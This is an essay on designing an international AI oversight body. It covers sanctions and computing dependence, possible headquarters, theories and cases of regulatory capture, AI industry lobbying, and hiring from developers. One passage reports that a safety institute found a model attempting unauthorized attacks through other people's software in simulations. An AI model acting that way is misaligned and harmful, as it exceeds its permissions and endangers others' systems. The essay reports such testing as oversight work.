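On October 9 the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court itself, cutting it off from dollars, American banks and American technology. Quell (2026), in *‘Piece by piece’*, reports that American companies had six months to end their business with it. According to *媒體：國際刑事法院儘管遭受制裁仍能繼續與美國IT公司合作* (2026), a summary of a Dutch newspaper report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the US Treasury issued a licence the same day, with no end date, that lets American firms keep supplying and maintaining the court's business software. If so, the court has avoided a sudden shutdown, but its use of that software now depends on a licence that could be withdrawn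 by a government that wants to dismantle the court.

The Netherlands prepared for weeks and urged suppliers not to go further than the sanctions required. Its strongest remaining option is the EU's blocking statute, which forbids European companies to obey the foreign sanctions it lists. In *The Clock Is Ticking*, Reboul (2026) urges the European Commission to activate it for the court before the American licence expires, which suggests that at least part of the exemption is temporary. But when the EU applied the statute to American sanctions on Iran in 2018, large European companies left Iran anyway because they could not afford to lose the American market.

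Three of the judges are suing in the United States to overturn the sanctions on them, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. The legal scholar Benjamin Thorne suggests in an interview in *US sanctions* (Anderson, 2026) that the American government may see the court as an "institutional pilot", a test of measures it could use on other organizations, though one case cannot confirm that. An AI body that the United States had joined would also be in a better position than the ICC, at least until the United States left.

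### The body's own computers

The court could switch to German office software, but a body that tests AI models also needs powerful chips, and those are much harder to replace. The testing body must run many copies of a model at once, store the results securely, and sometimes retrain a model to find out what it can do without its safeguards. The three largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are all American. Google builds frontier models, while Amazon and Microsoft have invested heavily in Anthropic and OpenAI. A body that rented its computing from them could be testing a model on machines owned by the model's developer or by one of that developer's main investors.

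Building a data center in the host state does not shield the secretariat from American law if an American company runs it. Milward told the British committee that Microsoft's infrastructure there was "not on wheels", that some services could run disconnected for a time, and that the company would defend its government customers in American courts. Those assurances are useful, but American sanctions bind American companies everywhere, and a 2018 American law lets investigators demand data from them even when it is stored abroad. Encryption protects stored files better than it protects a model in use, because processors have to work on decrypted data.

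The body could afford to own the machines. Suppose it has the $240 million a year from the funding example and buys 1,000 advanced chips at $50,000 each, including servers and networking, replacing them every four years. The hardware costs $12.5 million a year. With cooling, the chips draw about 1.5 megawatts, so electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $2 million a year. The total is roughly 6 percent of the budget, excluding the staff who run the cluster. If one copy of a very large model occupies 72 chips, the cluster can run 13 copies at a time, each serving many tests.

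Owning its chips would mainly give the body more time if a supplier cut it off. A cloud company can close an account within hours, but chips in the body's own building keep working after their maker ends support. The United States could still block the next purchase, since American companies design most of the best chips and American export rules apply to them. A government could also order a developer to withdraw a model from the testers, wherever the body has its headquarters.

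### Five possible seats

A headquarters near AI developers makes recruitment easier, because engineers can take the job without moving their families and can find another one nearby afterwards. Its staff also share schools, friends and former employers with the people they oversee. The UN's founders considered three hours' travel from Washington a sensible buffer against political interference. San Francisco is farther away, but US visa rules and sanctions apply there too.

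The table compares five seats. Most of the entries are judgments, since nobody has measured these places as hosts for an AI body.

| Seat | Developers and specialists | Publicly funded computing | Distance from developers' governments | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | OpenAI and Anthropic in the city, Google and Meta nearby | Large, but the US government controls it | None | One government controls visas, sanctions and most suppliers |
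| London | Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute | Isambard-AI in Bristol, over 5,000 chips | Moderate, as a close American ally with a major lab | National capital, dependent on American cloud companies |
| Geneva | Few in the city, more in Zurich and Lausanne | Alps in Lugano, over 10,000 chips | Good | High costs, and outside the EU's blocking statute |
| The Hague | Some in Amsterdam and Delft | Access to EU machines, including one in Germany with about 24,000 chips | Good, though the EU is itself an AI regulator | Seat of the Dutch government, and sanctions have already reached a court there |
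| Singapore | Regional offices and a national AI safety institute | Small | Good, but it needs both the United States and China | Limited freedom of the press and of protest |

San Francisco has the best labor market but is the worst choice for independence. China has picked Shanghai for its own AI cooperation organization, and American developers would distrust a headquarters there much as Chinese developers would distrust one in California. Nairobi, the UN's main seat in Africa, would address the complaint that Western countries host nearly all international organizations, but the oversight body would have to bring in most of its engineers and computers.

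Geneva looks strongest overall, narrowly ahead of The Hague. Most governments already have diplomats there, which matters to poor countries that cannot afford another embassy, and Switzerland has no frontier developer to protect. London would be better for hiring. I would take the worse labor market, since

 the body can pay engineers to move but cannot pay a host government to lose interest in its own companies.

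Splitting the body across several sites would make up for some of what Geneva lacks. The International Atomic Energy Agency has its headquarters in Vienna and regional inspection offices in Tokyo and Toronto. The EU agency that runs Europe's border databases has its headquarters in Tallinn, its main computers in Strasbourg and a backup site in the Austrian Alps. An AI body could likewise put its governing body and most of its staff in Geneva and a second group of staff in an EU country. A small office in San Francisco could handle tests that developers allow only on their own premises, but it should not keep records or sign findings.

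A second cluster of the same size would cost another 6 percent of the budget. The body would also need a headquarters agreement with each host, and each host government would gain some influence over it. Real decision-making could gradually shift to the San Francisco office, because the best-informed people would work there. Two clusters also give little protection if both use the same cloud company, bank or software supplier, since one sanctions order could then stop both. The body could test for this dependence by working without its main suppliers for one week each year.

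## How regulated industries gain influence over international bodies

AI developers can influence an oversight body by offering its staff jobs, supplying the information the staff rely on, and placing their own employees on national delegations. Companies in other industries have used such methods at international bodies for decades. It is much harder to prove that these methods changed a decision than to show that companies used them, and critics often call an organization captured after showing only that it did something an industry liked.

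### What counts as capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek regulation and shape it to their own advantage, contrary to the view that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. An industry may ask the state for cash, rules that keep out new competitors, rules that hold back rival products, or help in fixing prices. Stigler expected politically strong industries to prefer rules that keep out competitors over cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who want a share of it. The public loses more than the industry gains, but each consumer loses too little to have a reason to organize, while each company gains a lot.

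Stigler's evidence included limits on truck weights. By the early 1930s every American state had such limits, and the railroads, which were losing short-haul freight to trucks, wanted them low. He found lower limits in states where the railroads' average haul was short, and higher limits where many farmers owned trucks and where the roads were good. For four-wheel trucks these factors accounted for half the variation between states. The pattern fits his theory, though it would also appear if legislators had listened to farmers and worried about their roads. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article that made the idea famous.

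Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that later researchers too often assumed that whoever gained from a rule had arranged it. Almost every rule helps somebody, so a researcher looking for a beneficiary can nearly always find one. One of their examples is a 2002 article that compared the rules for starting a business in many countries and concluded that politicians and bureaucrats gained most from strict ones. Its lead author later set up the World Bank's *Doing Business* project with colleagues there. Carpenter and Moss also distrust the field's most quoted document, an 1892 letter from the lawyer Richard Olney to a railroad president. Olney advised him not to seek the repeal of the law that had created a federal railroad commission, because the commission would come to see things the railroads' way. The letter is evidence only of what one lawyer expected,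 and the commission may or may not have behaved that way.

Carpenter and Moss define capture as an industry deliberately and repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. To prove it, a researcher must define the public interest in a way that evidence could contradict, and show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest. The researcher must also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to cause an appreciable part of it. Carpenter and Moss concede that this strict test will miss some real cases. The test is a little easier to apply to an international organization than to a national regulator, because the organization's treaty usually states its purpose.

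Carpenter and Moss also think capture comes in degrees. A weakly captured regulator still leaves the public better off than no regulator would, so the remedy is to repair it. Strong capture does so much damage that the public would do better to abolish the regulator or start again. Industries don't always seek more rules, as Stigler expected them to. Sometimes companies get rules weakened or left unenforced, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. An AI developer with a long lead might welcome expensive tests that a start-up could not afford, but most developers would probably prefer tests without consequences.

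Bought capture and information capture also use different methods. Bought capture appeals to officials' self-interest through bribes, promised jobs, help with the agency's budget or threats of lawsuits. Information capture can affect even officials who are not swayed by any of these. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner 2010) studies American environmental rules, where the law requires the agency to consider everything anyone submits. Companies can send so many technical comments, letters and petitions that officials have no time to form their own view, and poorer groups give up trying to keep pace. Wagner argues that this can happen even if the companies are not trying to manipulate anyone.

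Wagner therefore disagrees with Carpenter and Moss, who hold that capture requires intent. The disagreement matters less to someone designing a new body than to a historian assigning blame, because the designer can limit the length of submissions without proving that anyone meant harm.

Cultural capture changes what officials believe. Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, American bank regulators repeatedly relaxed rules in ways the banks wanted. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, doubts that greed fully explains this and thinks many regulators sincerely believed that freer markets served the public. According to a ProMarket account of Kwak's work, officials are more likely to accept a view from people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status and people in their social circle. An AI evaluator who went to the same university as a developer's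 engineers, uses the same vocabulary and socializes with them is exposed to all three influences. But Kwak admits that cultural capture is hard to prove, since much of the deregulation could plausibly have been in the public interest, given what people knew then.

### When an official stays silent

Capture through payment is the easiest kind to analyze because it comes down to comparing two sums. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models a firm, an agency that inspects it, and a legislature that depends on the agency for information. The firm knows whether its costs are low. The agency sometimes finds out, and can then either prove it or pretend that it found nothing. If the agency hides the low costs, the firm can keep collecting payments meant for a less efficient firm, so it has a reason to buy the agency's silence.

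An official at an AI body could be in the same position after finding a dangerous capability in a model that a developer is about to release. Let D be what the developer gains if the official says nothing. The developer will spend at most D to get that result, but much of the money is wasted on the way. A bribe has to be hidden, and a future job comes with work attached. Let k be the fraction of the developer's spending that reaches the official as a real benefit, so the most the official can receive is k·D. An official who keeps quiet gives up s, the reward for reporting, such as a promotion or professional credit. There is also a probability p that someone discovers the silence, which would bring a penalty F. The official stays silent when

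k·D > s + p·F

Laffont and Tirole write the fraction k as 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the extra cost of getting one dollar's worth of benefit to the official. They include the risk of punishment in λ. Giving that risk its own term makes the effect of better detection easier to see.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a report would delay the release by 30 days, and each day is worth $4 million in profit, so D is $120 million. If k is 1 percent, up to $1.2 million can reach the official. The reward for reporting is $100,000. The chance of discovery is 10 percent and the penalty, mainly lost salary and pension, is $2 million, so p·F is $200,000. The official stays silent because $1.2 million is more than the $300,000 total of the reward and the expected penalty. The table changes one feature of the design at a time.

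| Change to the design | Most that can reach the staff | Cost to them of silence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.2 million | $300,000 | Silence |
| A ban on gifts and later jobs cuts k to 0.2% | $240,000 | $300,000 | Report |
| The developer may release the model with the dangerous feature disabled, which cuts D to $20 million | $200,000 | $300,000 | Report |
| Better career rewards double s to $200,000 | $1.2 million | $400,000 | Silence |
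| A second team repeats the tests, which raises p to 50% | $1.2 million | $1.1 million | Silence |
| Loss of the whole pension raises F to $3 million | $1.2 million | $400,000 | Silence |
| Five testers see the result, and any one can report it | $1.2 million | $1.5 million | Report |

In the last row, the developer has to buy off all five testers, because one honest report defeats the scheme. This is probably the cheapest protection on the list, though it reduces confidentiality somewhat because five people could leak the company's secrets.

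Penalties have limited force because a person can lose only so much and international officials usually have immunity from national courts for their official acts. Unless the executive head waives that immunity, the worst likely punishment is dismissal. Large rewards for finding danger would produce some false alarms, because the result of an AI test depends partly on how hard the testers try and which attempts they count. In Laffont and Tirole's model, by contrast, the agency can hide evidence but cannot forge it.

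Laffont and Tirole's main remedy is to reduce what a firm can gain from an official's silence. This has a drawback even if nobody ever offers a bribe, because the regulator in their model gives some firms less reason to cut their expenses, purely to make silence less valuable. The equivalent in AI would be milder consequences for a dangerous model. Firms would have little reason to bribe a body that could never delay a release, but such a body would also be of little use. Letting a developer disable the dangerous feature is a reasonable middle course, provided testers can confirm that it stays disabled.

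As D grows, the other terms matter less. If the release were worth $1.2 billion, $12 million could reach the staff, more than five testers or any pension rule could offset. The body would have to bring k close to zero, and jobs are harder to police than cash. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) shows that a firm may prefer offering jobs to paying bribes, because jobs let everyone see that the firm rewards lenient regulators.

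The developer's home government may also want an official to stay silent, and it can legally offer them a better post at home. Laffont and Tirole find that pressures from several interest groups can add up instead of canceling out. The condition does not cover cultural or information capture, in which an official stays silent without being paid because they sincerely think a finding is unimportant or never had time to read it.

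### The seabed regulator and its contractors

The International Seabed Authority, in Kingston, Jamaica, decides who may mine the ocean floor beyond national waters. Its treaty requires it to act for the benefit of humankind as a whole and to protect the marine environment. By the middle of 2026 it had signed about thirty exploration contracts with companies and government bodies but had approved no commercial mining.

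Several features of the International Seabed Authority's design favor mining. Contractors pay it fees, and members owe dues only until income from other sources, chiefly mining, can cover its costs. The expert commission that reviews applications meets mostly in private, and some of its members have worked for institutions that hold contracts. When the commission recommends a mining application, the Council of 36 governments can reject it only by a two-thirds majority. This rule protects applicants, so anyone who can influence the commission has most of what they need to get an application approved. In an AI body, a similar rule could instead protect inspectors.

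Michael Lodge, a British lawyer, headed the secretariat of the International Seabed Authority for eight years from 2017. In 2018 he appeared in a promotional video for a mining company that later became The Metals Company. The New York Times reported in 2022 that the Authority's staff had, years earlier, given mining executives data identifying valuable areas set aside for developing countries. The Authority maintained that it had followed its rules. In 2024 Kiribati, which had sponsored a contractor that worked with The Metals Company, nominated Lodge for a third term. The members instead elected Leticia Carvalho, a Brazilian oceanographer, by 79 votes to 34. Northey reports in *Seabed mining leader vows to investigate predecessor* that Lodge had been accused of mismanagement and of being too close to industry, and that Carvalho promised to work with Council members to investigate his dealings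 with contractors. Lodge rejected the accusations.

After the change of leader, the companies still exerted influence, now through threats. In March 2025, three months after Carvalho took office, The Metals Company announced that it would seek mining permits from the United States, which has never joined the seabed treaty. That July, the Authority opened an inquiry into whether the company was still keeping to its contracts. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that two of the company's subsidiaries then took the Authority to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, arguing that the inquiry was unfair. The tribunal's seabed chamber ruled on their requests for interim measures on July 18, 2026, leaving the main claims undecided. That month the Authority postponed its mining rules again and extended an exploration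 contract despite criticism.

By Carpenter and Moss's test, the charge of capture is unproven. The treaty supplies a standard, and there is some evidence that companies sought favors, but policy did not clearly shift toward the industry's interests. The March 2026 session left the mining code "both unfinished and deeply contested", according to JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026* (2026). Governments write that code, and their disagreements have delayed mining far more than any staff member could have sped it up. The staff's closeness to contractors would have mattered more if the secretariat could have approved mining itself, much as an AI secretariat might be able to approve a model.

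The mining companies have also asked for the observer status that the Authority gives to non-governmental organizations. *Navigating private sector contractor participation at the International Seabed Authority* (Lily, Robb and Harrould-Kolieb) argues that this would blur an important distinction, and calls for clear limits on how companies that the Authority regulates take part. An AI body could give developers their own category from the start, with a right to answer findings about their models but no general right to attend meetings.

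### Shipping dues, company delegates and the carbon price

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) in London writes the safety and pollution rules for world shipping. Each member country's dues depend mainly on its registered tonnage, and shipowners can register almost anywhere. Many choose Panama, Liberia or the Marshall Islands for their low taxes and light administration. A 2018 study by the anti-corruption group Transparency International found that five countries with such open registries supplied about 44 percent of the IMO's dues. Private companies in Virginia run the Liberian and Marshallese registries.

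A flag state gets no extra votes for having more tonnage, and shipowners have little control over the secretariat's income. If an owner moves a ship from Panama to Malta, Malta's share of the budget rises and Panama's falls, while the total stays the same. Shipowners can put pressure on flag states, however, because a government that earns registration fees knows it can lose ships to a competitor by supporting costly rules. Something similar could happen with AI if small countries competed to host data centers and then voted in their tenants' interests.

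Company representatives also sit in national delegations. In 2017 the research group InfluenceMap reported that 31 percent of the countries at a recent meeting of the International Maritime Organization's environment committee had business representatives in their delegations. These delegates speak with a government's authority, and until recently outsiders found it hard to learn who had argued for what. The organization had been slow to act on climate change. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol gave it the task of dealing with greenhouse gases from international shipping, but it did not set its first target for them until 2018.

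But dues and delegates do not fully explain how countries behaved. The Marshall Islands, one of the largest payers of dues, had often let staff of its registry company represent it. Yet its foreign minister came to London in 2015 to demand an emissions target, and in 2021 the country helped propose a carbon tax on ship fuel. Rising seas threaten the country's existence, and this evidently mattered more to its government than the registry did.

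The IMO's carbon pricing plan is a good recent test of who controls the organization. In April 2025 the IMO approved a draft, the Net-Zero Framework, which would limit emissions from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceeded the limits. The money would go into a fund to help developing countries. The framework needed a second vote that October. The United States threatened trade, port and other restrictions against countries that supported it, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year*. Singapore then proposed a delay, Saudi Arabia asked for a vote on it, and the delay passed by 57 to 49, as Lamart, Nicholls and Campbell report. Greece and Cyprus, which have large shipping industries, abstained, although the European Union supported the plan.

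On December 4, 2026, the governments deferred the decision again and adopted an outline for a new, weaker text, which they will negotiate next April. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the outline starts with one set of emissions limits instead of the framework's two. It also lets companies invest in their own cleaner-shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, an option based on a proposal from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Ships would not have to comply until 2030. Most countries still supported the core of the old framework, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026).

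The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the choice not to force a vote, arguing that a decision made at the expense of unity could complicate the later work on guidelines, verification and certification (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). He has a point, since a rule that the United States and the Gulf states refuse to enforce would cover much less of the world's shipping. But if a secretariat always waits for unity, the most determined minority controls how quickly the body can act.

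The International Chamber of Shipping, the industry's main trade association, had supported the framework because its members wanted one global rule, though some large shipowners opposed it. The decisive resistance came from the United States and oil-exporting states, several of which own their oil companies. Where the state owns the company, it makes little sense to ask whether the state or the industry was responsible. The same problem would arise with AI wherever a government treats its leading developer as a national asset.

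An AI body could still publish every delegate's employer and who paid for the trip, the simplest reform that critics of the IMO have asked for. It could also bar a developer's employees from speaking for any government. Small countries would reasonably object, because a company may be offering the only expert they can get. A fund to pay for independent advisers to small delegations would answer that objection at modest cost.

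### Pandemic advisers and the tobacco firewall

In June 2009 the WHO declared a pandemic of H1N1, a new influenza strain. The declaration triggered contracts that committed some governments to buying vaccine. The illness turned out milder than many had feared, and people asked who had benefited from the declaration. In 2010 the medical journal BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that three scientists who had helped write the WHO's 2004 advice on stockpiling flu drugs had also done paid work for the drugs' manufacturers. The scientists had disclosed such work elsewhere, but the WHO had not disclosed it to readers of the advice. The WHO had also kept secret the names of the members of the committee that advised it on the pandemic, saying it wanted to shield them from pressure.

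In 2011, an outside review committee led by the American physician Harvey Fineberg found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions, but it criticized how the organization disclosed and managed its advisers' interests. So the charge fails the last part of Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires proof that the companies acted to bring about the decision. Secrecy still harmed the WHO, because the organization could not show in time that its advice was honest, and some governments and citizens probably remembered this at the next outbreak.

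The companies in this case stood to gain from an alarm, whereas the developer in the earlier example gained from silence, and an AI body should expect both. A developer whose expert sits on an advisory panel could profit from a frightening report about a rival's model, or about freely downloadable models that undercut its prices. Restrictions based on such a report would be the kind of barrier Stigler had in mind. The body should therefore publish each adviser's interests alongside the advice, and exclude anyone whose employer sells the model in question or competes with it directly. The exclusion would disqualify many of the best-informed people in the field.

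Researchers can rarely prove what an industry intended, because they lack internal records of what its companies wanted and did. Tobacco is an exception. In the 1990s, American lawsuits forced cigarette companies to release millions of pages of internal files. A committee of experts used these files in 2000 to show that the companies had worked for years to undermine the WHO's campaign against smoking. The companies had hidden behind supposedly independent organizations, paid scientists without disclosing it and tried to turn other UN agencies against the WHO.

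The WHO's members responded with Article 5.3 of their 2003 tobacco treaty, which obliges governments to protect their health policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Under guidelines from 2008, officials should meet the companies only when strictly necessary to regulate them, and in public wherever possible. Governments should also refuse partnerships and gifts, keep the industry's employees off their delegations, and reject voluntary codes that companies offer in place of binding law.

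The firewall does not stop all lobbying. Reuters reported in 2017, based on internal documents, that Philip Morris International had sent a team to a treaty meeting in Delhi the year before and quietly lobbied delegates outside the conference hall. The company had also encouraged governments to send officials from trade and finance ministries, who tend to be friendlier to the industry than health officials. The rule has also made meetings less open. At the 2014 meeting in Moscow, governments removed the public because they could not tell who worked for tobacco companies.

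An AI body could not copy the whole arrangement. Researchers can show that smoking kills without a cigarette company's cooperation, but an AI tester needs the developer's model and often its engineers. People also disagree about whether AI developers' interests conflict with the public's as completely as those of cigarette companies. The parts worth copying are the public record of meetings, the refusal of gifts and partnerships, and the ban on industry delegates. The guideline on voluntary codes would be the most useful and the hardest to get adopted, because governments have so far based much of their cooperation with AI developers on voluntary promises.

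### What AI companies have done so far

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei and colleagues, is based on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how companies might influence US policy for their own benefit. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials discuss, and 13 mentioned advocacy, which includes ordinary lobbying. Ten described academic capture, in which companies fund or employ the researchers whom officials consult. Nine mentioned control over information, seven mentioned companies' high status, and seven mentioned their influence on the media. The experts worried mostly about missing or weak regulation, or about rules that stressed some goals and neglected others.

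These are the perceptions of a small sample of 17 people. A method that 15 experts mentioned is not necessarily more powerful than one that seven mentioned, because lobbying is easier to notice than an assumption that favours industry. Wei and colleagues also accept that companies have a legitimate part in making policy. The study lists places to look for industry influence, and agenda-setting is the one that formal rules about staff and money would not cover. A secretariat could run every test honestly but test only for the dangers that developers had suggested.

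The lobbying is easier to document. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Congress then considered a long ban on state regulation of AI, which much of the industry supported and the head of Anthropic publicly opposed. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a new political fund with more than $100 million for candidates who favor light national rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million in federal lobbying spending for 2025, and Meta reported about $26 million for all its business.

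This is good evidence that AI companies tried to influence regulation, but weaker evidence of capture, since the companies disagreed with one another and the industry lost the 2025 vote by a nearly unanimous margin. It also concerns American politics, because no international body yet has enough power over AI companies to be worth a campaign on that scale. European standard-setting is a closer parallel. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported in 2025 that more than half the members of the committee writing technical standards for the EU's AI Act came from companies or consultancies. Companies that follow those standards will generally count as complying with the law. The membership count shows who was involved in writing the standards, but not how they changed them.

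AI companies already have more knowledge and money than their regulators, and rapid technical change adds to that advantage, making the regulators especially prone to capture, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is more skeptical that industry is the main danger and argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to shut out competitors. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies whose income AI threatens might also try to influence a central regulator.

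The argument about competitors is a stronger objection to Stigler than to Carpenter and Moss, because companies that want no rules can still weaken the ones that exist. The argument about other interests is sound, so a log of meetings should cover unions, publishers, advocacy groups and their donors as well as developers.

Moss and Carpenter argue in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that critics have often exaggerated past capture and that defenses against it are common. None of the seabed, shipping and pandemic cases meets their full test for capture. A body that treated every conversation with a developer as corrupting would also make bad decisions about models it did not understand. Its testers need developers to tell them which safeguards are new and which test results come from a bug. Governments have let some company employees onto the UN's scientific panel on AI for the same reason.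 However, the strict test is better suited to judging accusations of capture than to designing protections against it. In the case of tobacco, a body that waited for internal company files before adopting any protections would have waited until 2000.

Wagner's proposals suggest how an AI body could get the industry's knowledge without depending on the industry. The staff could draft each rule or test before any outside group sees it, so that companies respond to the staff's framing. The body could limit the length of submissions and require a plain summary. It could also pay experts to argue for groups that cannot afford to take part. Wagner also suggests setting the dominant companies against one another. This might work well in AI, because each developer has the skill to find flaws in a competitor's safety claims and a commercial reason to publish them. Rivals would not expose a weakness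 they all share, or ask for a test that none of their models would pass, so the body would still need its own reviewers with no stake in any developer.

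## Hiring technical experts from the industry being overseen

Reviewers with no stake in any developer are hard to find, because most people who can judge a frontier model work for a developer, used to work for one, or could get a job at one within weeks. Outsiders fall behind quickly because companies keep much of what they know about their newest models secret from competitors. As a result, according to IFP, an American think tank, the US government has too few experts to brief policymakers, so briefings are rare, and those that happen are general and sanitized.

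Unless an oversight body hires experts from the AI industry, it will have few staff who can tell a thorough safety test from a weak one, and will end up asking the developer. Hiring them freely, however, brings in their ties to the companies the body tests. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the future*, counts staffing among the basic choices the founders of an AI institution make, and warns that institutions are difficult to change once they exist. Governments should therefore settle the rules on pay and conflicts of interest before the body advertises its first job.

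### What the UN, governments and developers pay

UN pay for professional staff follows the Noblemaire principle, named after Georges Noblemaire, who headed a League of Nations committee on staffing in 1921. Under this principle, an international organization should match the pay of the member country with the best-paid civil service, so that it can attract people from every member country. The League used Britain as its standard, and the UN uses the US federal government.

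A UN commission aims to keep the take-home pay of professionals in New York 10 to 20 percent above that of US officials in similar jobs in Washington, after adjusting for living costs. If a US official takes home $100,000 and New York is 10 percent more expensive than Washington, the equivalent pay is $110,000, and a 15 percent margin raises it to $126,500. Staff elsewhere get the same base salary plus a supplement that varies with local prices.

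The principle compares government pay only with pay in other governments. The main US federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000, however much a company would pay for the same skills. At the end of 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee.

Salaries at national institutes fall in between. The UK AI Security Institute offers £105,000 to £145,000 in its vacancy notice *Sub Team Lead*. The EU's AI Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. EU staff pay EU tax instead of national tax, so these salaries are worth more than they look.

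| Employer | Pay for an experienced specialist | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations, New York | Roughly $150,000 | Already deducted |
| UK AI Security Institute | £105,000 to £145,000 | Ordinary British tax |
| EU AI Office | $55,000 to $120,000 | Light EU tax |
| US federal government | Up to just under $200,000 | Ordinary American tax |
| OpenAI | Salary plus shares worth about $1.5 million on average | Ordinary American tax |

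An engineer with a $400,000 salary and an average OpenAI share award would keep about $1 million a year, assuming 45 percent tax, which is seven times the UN figure. The shares might turn out to be worth much less, and UN staff get a good pension and help with school fees, though the help with school fees is too small to close the gap.

### How Britain, the United States and the EU have recruited

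The UK's AI Security Institute has done best at hiring technical experts, with more than 100 technical staff. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister. Between them, its chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. These are individual examples, and any overseer should also publish the share of all its technical staff who came from AI developers.

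The institute has succeeded partly because it adds a "technical talent allowance" to the normal civil service salary and can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts. But some jobs need a security clearance, which usually requires at least two years' residence in Britain, or ten for the highest level.

The AI Security Institute has been close to the industry since it grew out of a 2023 meeting between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Yet in September 2026 it published a finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, in simulations, attempted unauthorized attacks through other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The institute has former OpenAI staff in senior posts, and they evidently did not prevent publication.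 This was a mild test of their independence, because the institute cannot delay a release.

In the United States, politics has disrupted the equivalent center more than the industry has. Its first director left in early 2025 and soon joined Anthropic. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to lead the center. But Burns had not finished joining when the department chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, instead. Fall resigned in July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the director of the center's parent agency took over temporarily.

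The center, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it has stopped publishing its research, and the administration recently asked its officials to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three senior officials will move there. Critics fear that the administration will soften the center's findings to please the industry, while others argue that being closer to the president could bring it more money. Representative Jay Obernolte, who is sponsoring a bill to make the center permanent, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director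 tells lawmakers*.

The difference shows in the results that outsiders can see. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American center with none. This is a rough measure, because developers choose what goes into those documents.

The EU has the strongest legal powers but a small staff to use them. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that the AI Office had more than 140 employees in the spring of 2026, over 40 of them in its safety unit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people in late July, when the office was about to gain the power to demand access to frontier models. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands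 Staffing* (Politis) counts 71 people across the two units that enforce the law. Eight think tanks have asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026).

Hiring rules and contract terms can be obstacles as well as pay. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications for about 40 more posts in 2027, if the budget allows. Applicants must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass a standard test for contract staff. The first contract lasts one year, and extensions can bring the total to six. The EU has still attracted good people, including an Oxford researcher, a Google employee and an evaluator from the British institute. An international body could drop the citizenship rule and recruit in India, Canada, Britain and the United States, which might help it more than raising salaries.

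### What officials do before they leave for industry

The "revolving door" is the movement of staff between an overseer and the companies it oversees. Critics assume that officials go easy on companies that may later hire them, but officials might also get good job offers from these companies by proving to be tough opponents. Researchers have found evidence of both effects.

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) studied examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office, some of whom later join the law firms that file the applications. Each examiner handles applications from many firms, so the researchers compared how the same person treated a future employer and other firms. Examiners granted roughly 12 to 18 percent more patents to the firms that later hired them. Someone who approved 70 of every 100 ordinary applications would have approved about 80 of the future employer's. Examiners were also more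 lenient toward other firms they might plausibly have joined, and the effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. The resulting patents received fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the extra approvals went to weaker inventions.

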